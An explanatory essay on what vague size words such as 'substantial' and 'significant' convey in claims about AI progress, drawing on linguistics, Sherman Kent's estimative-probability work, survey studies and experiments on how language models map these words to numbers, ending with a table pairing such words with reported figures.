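# What "substantial" and "significant" mean in claims about AI progress

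## What does a claim of "substantial" progress leave unsaid?

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often call progress "substantial", a gain "significant" or a speed-up "dramatic". These words are vague magnitude terms, which describe the size of a change or an effect but have no fixed numerical boundary. They appear in official assessments, company safety policies and expert forecasts, and readers of those documents often have to decide what to do about the change.

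The *International AI Safety Report* contains a typical example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs this review of the evidence, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote: "General-purpose AI systems have become substantially more capable, affordable, and widely adopted". (General-purpose systems are those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT.) Few people who follow the field would dispute the sentence. To know what it claims, though, a reader has to settle six things:

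- The quantity. Capability, affordability and adoption are three different quantities, and each could have changed by a different amount. The grammar even allows a reading on which only capability rose "substantially".
- The unit. Adoption has an obvious one, the number of users. Capability could mean test scores, the length of the tasks a system completes, or the market value of its work. Affordability could mean the price of an answer or the cost of building a model.
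- The baseline, meaning whatever the writer compares the change with.
- The period. The sentence stands under a heading for updates since January 2025, and the report covers evidence published before December 2025, so the period is about eleven months. Anyone who meets the sentence as a quotation elsewhere loses that information.
- The scope. The claim could concern the best model or the one most people use, and it could concern English speakers or everyone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and 12% of those about Ethiopia.
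- The cut-off, or how much change is enough to earn the word.

Bengio and colleagues give figures for several of these changes elsewhere in the report. The sentence only summarizes their case, but most people read and repeat summaries.

Whether progress counts as substantial can depend on the baseline. Writers on AI compare a change with an earlier date, an earlier trend, or the same task done without AI. Bengio and colleagues include four OECD scenarios for 2030. In one of them, progress slows after 2025, but AI systems still become useful assistants that retain relevant memories and correct their own errors on longer tasks. A forecaster who predicted "substantial progress by 2030" could count this outcome as a success because the systems are substantially better than those of 2025, while a critic could count it as a failure because progress was slower than in earlier years.

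Comparing work done with and without AI measures the effect of using AI, not how much AI improved from one year to the next. Bengio and colleagues report studies in which software developers with AI assistants completed certain tasks 20–30% faster than those without, and one study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks.

### How words for size work

Linguists class "substantial" with "tall", "large" and "expensive" as gradable adjectives, which place a thing somewhere on a scale. On a standard analysis, which the linguist Christopher Kennedy developed in a 2007 paper on vagueness and grammar, "tall" links a person to a height, and "Safia is tall" is true when her height passes a standard that the context sets. The same rule covers claims about AI:

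"x is substantial" is true if and only if μ(x) > θ(C)

Here x is a change, μ(x) is its measured size, C is the comparison class (the other changes that the speaker has in mind) and θ(C) is the threshold for that class. In "substantially more capable", μ(x) is capability now minus capability at the baseline. "More capable" is true if that difference is above zero. "Substantially" raises the threshold by an amount that the writer does not state.

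Whether progress counts as substantial depends heavily on the comparison class, C. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI training methods have become two to six times more efficient each year, meaning that they need that much less computing power to produce a model of a given performance. A 20% cut in a year would be substantial for an airline's fuel use, but an AI company whose training methods needed only 20% less computing power than a year earlier would have fallen far behind its field. On Kennedy's account, a thing must also stand out from the average of its class rather than just exceed it, which is why someone a millimetre above average height is not tall.

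Some gradable words have a natural cut-off because their scale has an end. A glass is full when no more fits in, and a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is fully solved at 100%. The scale for "substantial" has no end, so only context can set the cut-off θ, and context rarely sets it exactly.

The word "substantial" has borderline cases. If a rise of 30 points on a test is substantial, then surely a rise of 29.9 points is too, and so is 29.8. Enough of these steps lead to the absurd conclusion that a rise of 0.1 points is substantial. This is the sorites paradox, and philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but that nobody can know where it is, which most philosophers find hard to believe. Whether or not a sharp boundary exists, further research into the test scores will not settle whether a rise of 9 points was "substantial".

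A vague word can still carry information. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes a model in which the threshold for "tall" is itself uncertain and follows a bell curve, centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On that model a person of 175 cm has a 16% chance of counting as tall. The chance is 50% at 180 cm, 84% at 185 cm and 98% at 190 cm. Hearing that someone is tall rules out no height altogether, but it shifts belief towards the greater ones. For a change of size m, the rule is:

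P(m | "substantial") ∝ P(m) × P(θ < m)

A reader multiplies the probability they gave each size beforehand by the chance that this size would pass the threshold, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a reader thinks a model's score rose by 2, 10 or 30 points, with each equally likely, and that these rises have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the author's threshold for "substantial". If the author calls the rise "substantial", the reader should give the three sizes probabilities of about 7%, 33% and 60%. A stricter reader who starts with the same beliefs about the score, but puts the chances of passing at 1%, 10% and 80%, should end up at about 1%, 11% and 88%. The stricter reader comes to believe in a bigger change, and is the one misled if the author used the word loosely.

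In a 2017 model of this kind by Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman, the listener also works out where the threshold probably lies by asking which threshold would make the word worth saying. "Tall" would be true of nearly everybody if the threshold were very low, and of almost nobody if it were very high. The likely threshold therefore depends on what the listener already expected. If the model carries over to AI, someone who expects very fast progress will hear "substantial" as a larger amount than someone who expects little.

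Leaving the threshold open can also be justified. A writer who knows only that a change was fairly big can truthfully call it "substantial", whereas an exact figure would imply knowledge the writer doesn't have. More specific claims are also less likely to be true. This is a good defence of "substantial" when no measurement exists, but a weak one when the writer has the number.

The vagueness of "substantial" does the most harm when the change it describes is of middling size. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a similar problem with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In a 2026 essay, she compares such a concept to a fuzzy cloud, which is a good landmark from far away. Twenty years ago every AI system fell short of every definition of AGI, so the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's best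 systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', and Toner notes that serious people have declared AGI achieved while others put it a decade or more away. The same goes for "substantial". If a capability has grown a hundredfold, it passes any reasonable threshold, and arguing about the word is a waste of time. Whether a middling change counts depends on the threshold, and middling changes are the ones people argue about.

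In Toner's example, a person who calls a system "generally" intelligent has to choose a threshold and also decide which tasks count and how heavily, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. Calling a system "capable" requires the same decision. Two people could agree on every test score and on the threshold and still disagree about whether capability rose substantially, because one cares about mathematics and the other about household robots.

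### Vagueness, ambiguity and "significant"

Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity. A vague word like "tall" has many possible readings that are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". An ambiguous word has separate meanings that can be far apart, as "bat" does in baseball and zoology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, speakers can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning they intended, but they cannot settle a borderline case of a vague word that way. Someone can explain that by "child" they meant a young person and not a son or daughter, but they cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. They can only replace it with a sharper concept, which others can then judge by whether it is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage.

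"Substantial" is mainly vague. "Significant" is vague and ambiguous at once, with at least three senses in writing about AI.

In statistics, a result is significant if it would be rare when there is no real difference. Even a tiny difference can be significant if the study is big enough. In ordinary prose "significant" often means large, as when Bengio and colleagues write of "significant capability gains" from new techniques. It can also mean having important consequences, as when Bengio, in his foreword to the same report, calls AI possibly "the most significant technological transformation of our time". A small gain in a model's ability to help with weapons could be more important than a large gain at chess.

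The best-known example of the confusion comes from spaceflight. In January 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used slides from Boeing to brief NASA on the possible damage. NASA officials concluded that the shuttle was in no danger, but it broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, later critiqued one of the slides in detail, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces his notes.

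The slide uses "significant" or "significantly" five times. The engineers wrote that their computer model had overpredicted damage "significantly" in tests, that foam needed "significant" energy to penetrate a tile, that it could then do "significant" damage (a point they made twice), and that the flight conditions were "significantly" outside the test data. Tufte described a range of meanings for the word. At one end, it meant something like "detectable" in a calibration exercise of little relevance. The other meanings he gave were "an amount of damage so that everyone dies" and "a difference of 640-fold". He added that none of the five uses appeared to refer to statistical significance.

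The factor of 640 comes from the bottom of the slide, where the engineers gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the test. The line above it reads only "significantly outside of test database", and a busy manager could take "significantly" to mean "somewhat". Tufte (2003) cited the slide in *Rhetorical ploys in evidence presentations*, a notebook entry from the same month as the Board's report, as a case of "verbal fudge factors" used in place of a measured error.

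The slide shows that trained engineers, writing for colleagues about a matter of life and death, used one word for quantities that had almost nothing in common. It would go too far to blame the accident on this wording. Tufte was reading the slide after the disaster, and the Board also found that managers had turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the damage and had grown used to foam strikes.

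### Size and likelihood in one forecast

Forecasts add another kind of vagueness because they use words for how likely something is as well as how big it is. "Likely", "almost certain" and "a realistic possibility" are verbal probabilities. The sentence "the effect is likely to be substantial" combines a verbal probability with a word for size.

Some institutions define their terms for likelihood but not for size. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a government yardstick that assigns a range of probabilities to each likelihood term. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, forecasts that attackers' use of AI "will highly likely increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions". The yardstick defines "highly likely", but the size of the increase is left undefined, so a rise of 1% would make the forecast true.

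Bengio and colleagues write that, if current trends continue, "experts expect AI capabilities to advance substantially by 2030", but they don't specify how likely the advance is or how large it would be. "Expect" could mean a probability of 60% or of 99%.

A probability of "substantial" progress is ambiguous unless the forecaster also states how much progress counts as substantial. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a score will rise by at least 5 points, a 50% chance of at least 15 and a 10% chance of at least 40. The forecaster could then honestly put the probability of a "substantial" rise at 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the cut-off.

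The remedy is to operationalize the vague term, which means replacing it with a named measure, a baseline and a cut-off. Experts disagree about whether AI that helps with AI research could "dramatically accelerate" progress. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that instead asked whether the next few years could include a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The baseline is the pace of 2018–2024 and the cut-off is three times that pace. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) gave 8%. If asked only whether dramatic acceleration was possible, everyone in both groups could have said yes, and the answers would not have shown this difference.

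Someone chose threefold as the cut-off for "dramatic", and twofold or fivefold would have fit the word equally well. Answering the question also requires an agreed way to measure six years' worth of progress, which is harder to settle than the cut-off.

Even so, a question of this form can be used to check calibration, which is how closely forecasters' stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is compatible with both a 20% and an 8% chance. It also requires outcomes that people with opposing views would record the same way, and the word "substantial" alone does not define such outcomes.

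## What numbers do people and language models attach to these words?

Most of the evidence on how people turn vague words into numbers concerns words for likelihood. The best-known case is an American intelligence estimate from March 1951, in which analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the office that produced the estimate. A few days after it came out, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for, Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for other intelligence officers. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in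 mind. Each gave a different figure, from about 20% to about 80%.

The disagreement inside the board worried Kent even more than the misunderstanding with a reader. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had spent months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant. In another case, an intelligence analyst wrote that a ceasefire could break down within a week, and later explained that he meant a 30% chance. The colleague who had helped him prepare the sentence thought the chance was 80%, and until then both had believed they agreed. A panel of AI experts could also approve the words "substantial progress" while some of them meant a 10% gain and others a tenfold one.

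Kent and a fellow board member, Maxwell Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up because neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt they started from the numbers and kept to five levels:

| Phrase | Lowest probability | Central probability | Highest probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
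| Almost certain | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| Probable | 63% | 75% | 87% |
| Chances about even | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Probably not | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2% | 7% | 12% |

The chart has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 15% has no phrase for it. Kent also left "possible" off the list because he wanted to reserve it for important events that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate. He banned adjectives in front of it, which would have ruled out "a serious possibility".

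Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent granted the point but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it". He also noticed a problem with his own chart, which arises because words for likelihood suggest an attitude as well as a number. A 30% chance of something dangerous deserves attention, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably stop worrying about it.

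### What people take likelihood words to mean

Kent's chart shows what he wanted the words to mean, and NATO intelligence analysts ran a small experiment to find out how readers interpreted them. Twenty-three officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general, read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", which were identical except for the probability phrase. They gave the probability they would infer from each sentence if they read it in an intelligence article. Most gave similar figures for "better than even", but in general the answers varied enormously and did not follow Kent's ranges, even though the officers knew his scale.

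Bigger surveys of the general public have found much the same. In 2018 Andrew and Michael Mauboussin published a survey of 1,700 people. Collins reports in *Words of estimative probability* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". Answers from Kent's board had spanned the same range for "serious possibility". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski analysed an online quiz in which over 5,000 people put numbers on 19 phrases. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which official British usage defines as a 40–50% chance.

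Group averages vary much less than individual answers. Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990) collects the average answers from 20 studies, which covered 52 expressions and tested mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average changed only modestly from study to study, despite differences in the participants, questions and context. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Even "certain" averaged only 95%, and "impossible" averaged 1%.

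Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" to a word roughly halves its distance from the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from certainty, so "very likely" should be 15 points from it, at 85%. A negative prefix has the same effect at the other end, which puts "unlikely" at about 15% rather than the 30% that would mirror "likely".

Individual readers can disagree about what a word means even when the averages for different countries match. If half the readers in every country take a word to mean 40% and the other half take it to mean 80%, every national average will be 60%, but any two readers will have an even chance of being 40 points apart. The average is useful to someone writing for a large audience, but of little use to an adviser writing for one minister.

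People also underestimate how differently others interpret these phrases. In a 1988 study, Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of those interpretations. This may be why Kent's colleagues saw no need to compare numbers before they approved the text.

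The way researchers ask the question seems to matter little. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people for the best number for each phrase, the range of acceptable numbers for each phrase, and the phrases that suit a given number. The three methods gave highly consistent results.

### How vague a word is to one person

A survey that asks for a single number misses some of a word's vagueness. One person may feel that "likely" fits 70% and 80% equally well and 60% less well. Psychologists describe this with a membership function, which scores each probability from 0 (the word does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly).

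Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, worked out such functions from comparisons. They displayed probabilities as spinners, which are discs with a coloured sector. The larger the sector, the more likely a pointer is to stop on it. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The participant sees a word, such as "likely", and two spinners, for example one that is 60% coloured and one that is 80% coloured.
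2. The participant indicates which spinner the word describes better, and how much better.
3. The participant repeats this for many other pairs of spinners.
4. The researchers calculate the set of scores that best reproduces all these judgments and set the highest score at 1.

As a check, Wallsten and colleagues reversed the task, showing participants one spinner and two words and asking which word described the spinner better. The scores from the first task predicted these answers satisfactorily. People differed a lot from one another, but each person's judgments were stable. Because pair comparisons take a long time, *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared them with direct ratings of how well a word fits each probability. The ratings were quicker and gave a good approximation.

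A membership function can be reduced to a single number by taking an average of the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each one:

W = Σ p × μ(p) / Σ μ(p)

Here p is a probability and μ(p) is its score. Suppose someone's scores for "likely" are 0.5 at 60%, 1 at 70%, 1 at 80%, 0.5 at 90% and 0 elsewhere. The weighted average is 75%. A second person could have the same average with scores spread over a much wider range of probabilities, and a survey that collected only each person's best number might find no difference between them.

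*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reviews this research and reports that most functions have a single peak, while a sizeable minority rise all the way to 100% or fall all the way from 0%. Most functions also cover a fairly wide range of probabilities, so the words are vague even to one person on one occasion. A few expressions, such as "even odds", are close to exact.

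A function for "substantial" would probably keep rising too, like the curve for "tall" described earlier, because a substantial change is still substantial when it gets bigger. Researchers could measure it by replacing the spinners with pairs of changes, such as a 5-point and a 15-point rise on the same test. They would first have to tell participants which test it was and how fast scores on it usually rise. The function would hold only for that setting.

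Budescu and Wallsten also distinguish vague probabilities from vague events. "There is a good chance that it will be above 75°F at noon" attaches a vague probability to an exact event, and forecasters routinely make such statements. "There is a 70% chance that it will be warm at noon" attaches an exact probability to a vague event, which Budescu and Wallsten consider meaningless. "A 70% chance of substantial progress in AI" has the same fault until the forecaster adds a cut-off for "substantial".

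### Words for size and quantity

Researchers have done less work on words for size. In 1959 the psychologist Norman Cliff proposed that adverbs work as multipliers. If people rate how intense various adjectives are, alone and with an adverb in front, each adverb changes the rating by a roughly constant factor:

intensity of "slightly bad" = c(slightly) × intensity of "bad"

If the factor for "slightly" were 0.5, for example, the word would halve the intensity of both "bad" and "pleasant". Tabach notes in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) that Cliff's surveys showed adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can behave like this. But the intensities are ratings of how strong a word feels, with no physical unit. Even if "substantially" had a stable factor on such a scale, a reader would still not know whether a "substantially better" test score had risen by 5 points or 25.

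Words for quantity can be compared with a count. Sonia Ramotowska and colleagues studied "many" and "most" in 2024. Research in this area finds that people attach different numbers to such words but tend to keep the words in the same order. For *VAQUUM* (2025), Wong, Nouwen and Gatt showed 203 people photographs of 2 to 100 objects. Participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many apples in the image", giving 20,300 ratings in total. The more objects a picture contained, the higher people rated "many" and "a lot of", and the lower they rated "few" and "a few". The curves for "many" and "a lot of" were almost identical.

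People were somewhat more willing to accept "many" when the objects were of a kind that is large in real life, so ten elephants may count as many when ten beans do not. The comparison class therefore affected their judgments, though the number of objects had a much stronger effect. Ratings also varied more between people than between kinds of object.

Wong and colleagues ran the same pictures through AI models that process both images and text. In one experiment, two of the five models correlated moderately with the human ratings, at up to 0.54, and two others did not distinguish between the words. For most models the results also depended on the prompt, and the resemblance to people disappeared when the question was no longer about the amount.

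Across all these studies, people agree far more about the order of vague words than about the numbers attached to them. Kucharski tested order directly with a quiz that had people choose which of two phrases conveys the higher probability. Nobody ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen". People agreed much less about phrases in the middle of the scale, and they split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely. Some changed their answer when they saw the same pair again in reverse order.

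If words for size behave in the same way, a reader can trust that an author who calls one gain "slight" and another "dramatic" thinks the second was bigger. Comparing words across authors is much less reliable, because one author's "substantial" may be larger than another's "dramatic". People may also disagree about which of two near-synonyms, such as "substantial" and "considerable", means the larger gain.

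Researchers have measured very little about "substantial" itself. The experiments above concern likelihood, quantity or felt intensity, and none establishes how large a change has to be before most people call it substantial. In the most direct measurement, a language model, rather than people, interpreted the word "substantially".

### Ten words of size and one language model

Tabach's experiment from May 2026 tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model had to divide a team of architects' time among three tasks, including innovation, with shares adding up to 100%. It received an instruction in words and had to respond with a number, which a program used to calculate the result for a simulated business.

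Tabach ordered the ten words from weak to strong, grouping those that were supposed to be about equally strong: "slightly" and "marginally"; "somewhat" and "mildly"; "moderately"; "considerably" and "substantially"; "significantly"; and "drastically" and "dramatically".

In one version of the task, Tabach told the model only that architects should spend, for example, "substantially more time on innovation". In the other, the instruction also included the share of time the team currently spent on innovation, which was one of ten values between 0% and 89%. Tabach ran every combination 30 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each temperature had 300 runs without a starting value, 3,000 with one, and 10 checks that the model could carry out exact numerical requests. The total was 3,310 runs per temperature, or 6,620 for both.

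Without a starting value, and with randomness at its minimum, the ten words produced only five different median answers:

| Word | Median share of time for innovation |
| --- | --- |
| moderately | 0.45 |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| drastically, dramatically | 0.70 |

The four weakest words gave 0.50 in every run. A manager who asks for "slightly" more innovation probably does not expect it to take up half of everyone's time. Tabach suggests that 0.50 may be a hedge, the least committal number available when the model cannot determine how big a change to make. But the experiment did not test an instruction without an adverb, such as "spend more time on innovation". If the model also gives 0.50 for that, the weak words may have had no effect.

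Stronger words generally led to higher numbers. The rank correlation between Tabach's order and the model's answers was 0.845, where 1 would mean that stronger words always went with higher numbers. Two results didn't fit the order. "Moderately" came out below "slightly", possibly because it reads as an instruction to keep things moderate. "Considerably" came out above "substantially", although Tabach had placed them at the same level. Raising the temperature spread the answers out but hardly changed the correlation, which was 0.834.

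### Why the starting value outweighed the word

When the model was given the current share, that share predicted its answer much better than the word did. Tabach used a test that ranks all the answers and measures how much of the variation in rank goes with a given factor. The current share accounted for 0.782 of that variation and the word for 0.079, about a tenfold difference. The two figures come from separate tests, so they are not shares of one total.

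Some of that difference arises because Tabach measured the new share of time, which includes the old share. If a respondent always added 3 percentage points for the weakest word, 6 for the next, and so on up to 30 for the strongest, the starting value would still account for about 90% of the ordinary variance in that respondent's answers. This calculation uses Tabach's ten starting values and ignores the limit at 100%. A ratio of ten to one is therefore compatible with completely stable word meanings.

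The size of the changes is better evidence that the meanings shifted. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, the strong words led to a share about 40 percentage points higher than the weak ones. The gap was 5 points at a starting value of 50% and zero at 75%, where all ten words gave a median of 80%. The rank correlation between the order of the words and the answers also fell, from above 0.91 at starting values of up to 10% to about zero at 75%.

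The ceiling explains part of this collapse. A share of time cannot exceed 100%, so a team that already spends 75% on innovation can add at most 25 points, which makes a 40-point gap between strong and weak words impossible. The model made smaller changes as the starting value rose, whichever word it received, and the changes for strong words could shrink more because they had been larger. But the model still had room to give different answers at 75%. It could have answered 77% for "slightly" and 95% for "drastically", but it answered 80% for both. Tabach thinks the model combines the strength of the word with the room left to move, and gives more weight to the room.

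At a starting value of 89%, the model often made no change. With the temperature at its minimum, the five weakest words led to small increases every time. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model left the share unchanged in all 30 runs for each word, typically explaining that the shares had to add up to 100%. It did the same in 29 of 30 runs for "dramatically", but in only 2 of 30 for "drastically", where it usually raised the share to about 91%. Tabach thinks the model took "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", a request it could still satisfy. When the model had no starting value, "dramatically" and "drastically" had produced identical medians.

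People might do something similar. A sensible assistant would also treat "substantially increase" differently at 5% and at 89%, and on the linguists' account of gradable words, the threshold moves with the context. Tabach had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would treat ten words as identical at 75%, and the experiment cannot show that the model understands these words worse than people do. Tabach plans to give the same ten words to people.

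Tabach also devised the order of the words. It draws on a standard grammar of English, but only "slightly", "somewhat" and "mildly" appear in that grammar's lists, and nobody has checked the full order with English speakers. Where the model departs from the order, the order may be wrong. The results also come from one small model and one artificial task in which every instruction was for an increase, so quoting 0.60 or 0.70 as the meaning of "substantially" for AI systems in general would be a mistake.

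### Likelihood words across 19 models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) compares how 19 models interpret 11 likelihood expressions. The models range from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to large commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked each model ten times for the probability that each expression stands for, and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

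On average, the models' estimates ranked the words in the same order as people's and were almost identical to them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models' estimates tended to be higher than people's. Estimates for "possible" differed most, both between models and people and among the models, averaging about 51% for models and about 37% for people.

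This upward shift makes the models' scale more symmetrical than the human one. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, as the halving rule predicts if "likely" means 70% and "unlikely" 15%. The models' figures add up to about 96%. So if a model writes that side effects are unlikely, and uses the word for the same probability it assigns to it when asked, patients will tend to think the risk is lower than the model's figure. Petridis and colleagues found some sign that the shift is about 2 points bigger for negative words than for positive ones, but they treat that as only suggestive.

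Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but answers differed more between models. It also led to some odd failures. For example, GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how likely the exact text of the question was to appear in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models can translate from numbers to words and back. A model received a random number between 0 and 100 and gave a word for that probability. In a separate conversation, it turned that word back into a number. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses only a limited set of numbers. With k numbers, the average error is at least 25/k points, or about 2.8 points for nine numbers. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

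GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 6.6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Tabach's experiment, by 15. Four models did worse than always answering 50, including GPT-5.4 nano, at 26.8 points, and Mistral-7B, whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Within a family, larger models were generally more consistent, so Tabach's results may not carry over to bigger models, although likelihood words are a different task.

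The tests used only ten answers per word and a single wording of each question, and the human averages date from 1990 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues also left out comparative phrases such as "slightly more probable". They point out that "more likely" can describe a rise from 10% to 15% or one from 40% to 90%. Claims about AI progress are nearly always comparative, so they are ambiguous in the same way.

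### When a model has its own view of the claim

Petridis and colleagues tested likelihood words without attaching them to statements. In real texts, a likelihood word qualifies a claim, and the model may have its own estimate of how likely that claim is. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues tested whether that estimate affects how a model interprets the word.

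Ninety-four people first read sentences that nobody could check, such as one in which a named person believes it is unlikely that their boss has two pets. They then estimated how probable that person thought it was. Ten language models answered the same kind of question, and seven of them matched the most common human answers better than the average participant did. A model can do this by always giving the typical answer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's, so asking a model what "likely" means gives a fair idea of how a typical reader understands the word, but not of how much readers differ.

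Belem and colleagues then switched to general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. Whether a statement is true should not affect the answer, because the question is still what the speaker believes. But the six models that had matched people best gave probabilities 7 points lower on average for false statements, a much larger difference than people showed. The gap varied greatly from word to word, and for "possible" it was 49.5 points. On another 400 statements taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a gap, ranging from about 6 to 17 points.

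These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but the August 2026 results can't show whether they do, because they involved no statements that a model could believe or disbelieve.

The effect also appeared when ChatGPT wrote headlines. In an example from June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave it two passages with the same structure, both saying that scientists believed something was "probable". The headline began "Scientists Conclude" when the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and "Study Suggests Possible Link" when the claim was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. The vaccine claim is false, so a cautious headline does less harm, but a reader who asked for a summary of what the scientists believed got a mixture of their confidence and the model's, and couldn't tell which was which.

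A language model's information about AI progress may be out of date, because most of it comes from text written before a certain date and AI changes quickly. If researchers write that a new system can "probably" do something that no system could do when the training data ended, a model summarising their report may weaken "probably" to "possibly". It would not weaken a claim that fits its training data. These studies did not test this case, but it follows the same pattern as the trivia questions and the headlines.

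Language models could misinterpret words for size in a similar way. If Lassiter and Goodman's account of listeners also applies to them, a model that predicts slow progress would interpret "substantial" as a smaller change than the author meant, and might give a smaller figure if someone asked for one.

More errors can arise when one model turns a figure into a word in a report and another turns the word back into a figure or acts on it. In the round-trip test, even the best model lost 4.5 points on average when it decoded its own words, and two different models may attach different figures to the same word. In Tabach's experiment, "slightly" and "somewhat" led to the same action, so choosing carefully between them would have made no difference. If the report omits the original figure, neither the second model nor a human reader can detect the error.

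## How large is "substantial" in AI reports that also give a figure?

Some writers give a figure along with a word such as "substantial", so readers can see how large a change the word describes. The table below has thirteen examples. Nine come from the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, by Bengio and colleagues. The other four come from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an August 2025 post in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecasts after OpenAI released GPT-5.

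Each example pairs a word for size with a figure for the same quantity, or nearly the same one. The examples are not a random sample, and they favour contrasts between weak and strong words. They can show that one word covers changes of very different sizes, but not how often that happens or what AI writers usually mean by the word. The ratios in brackets are calculated from the reported figures, and the rows run roughly from the smallest ratio to the largest.

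Several rows use time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

| Word | Number | Measure | Baseline | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "somewhat longer" timelines | 50% to 45% (1.1x) | Chance that AI can fully automate AI research by the start of 2033 | His estimate in early 2025 | Redwood Research |
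| "somewhat faster", "not much faster" | Doubling in 135 days, not 210 (1.6x) | Growth of time horizons in 2025 | Historical pace | Redwood Research |
| "substantially less likely" | 25% to about 15% (1.7x) | The same chance, by the start of 2029 | His estimate in early 2025 | Redwood Research |
| "substantially faster" | Doubling in 96 days, not 170 (1.8x) | Growth of time horizons to 2028 | The pace he expected | Redwood Research |
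| "modest impact" | 10.7% to 21.6% (2.0x) | People's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos | No warning labels | Bengio and colleagues |
| "drop sharply" | 50% to below 25% (over 2x) | AI success rate on four-hour software tasks | Tasks of 2.5 hours | Bengio and colleagues |
| "dramatically accelerate" | Six years' progress in two (3x) | Pace of AI progress | Pace of 2018–2024 | Bengio and colleagues |
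| "lengthening rapidly" | Doubling every seven months (3.3x a year) | Time horizons | Trend since 2019 | Bengio and colleagues |
| "increased rapidly" | 200 million to 700 million (3.5x) | Weekly ChatGPT users | A year earlier | Bengio and colleagues |
| "grown dramatically" | 2.5x, 2–6x and 5x a year | Training data, efficiency of training methods, computing power | The year before | Bengio and colleagues |
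| "rapid progress" | Under 2% to about 25% (over 12x) | Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | The test's release in 2024 | Bengio and colleagues |
| "large" variation | 1.4% to 18% (13x) | Use of AI in different US industries | The lowest industry | Bengio and colleagues |
| "rapid gains" | A few seconds to 30 minutes (several hundred times) | Time horizon at 80% success | 2019 | Bengio and colleagues |

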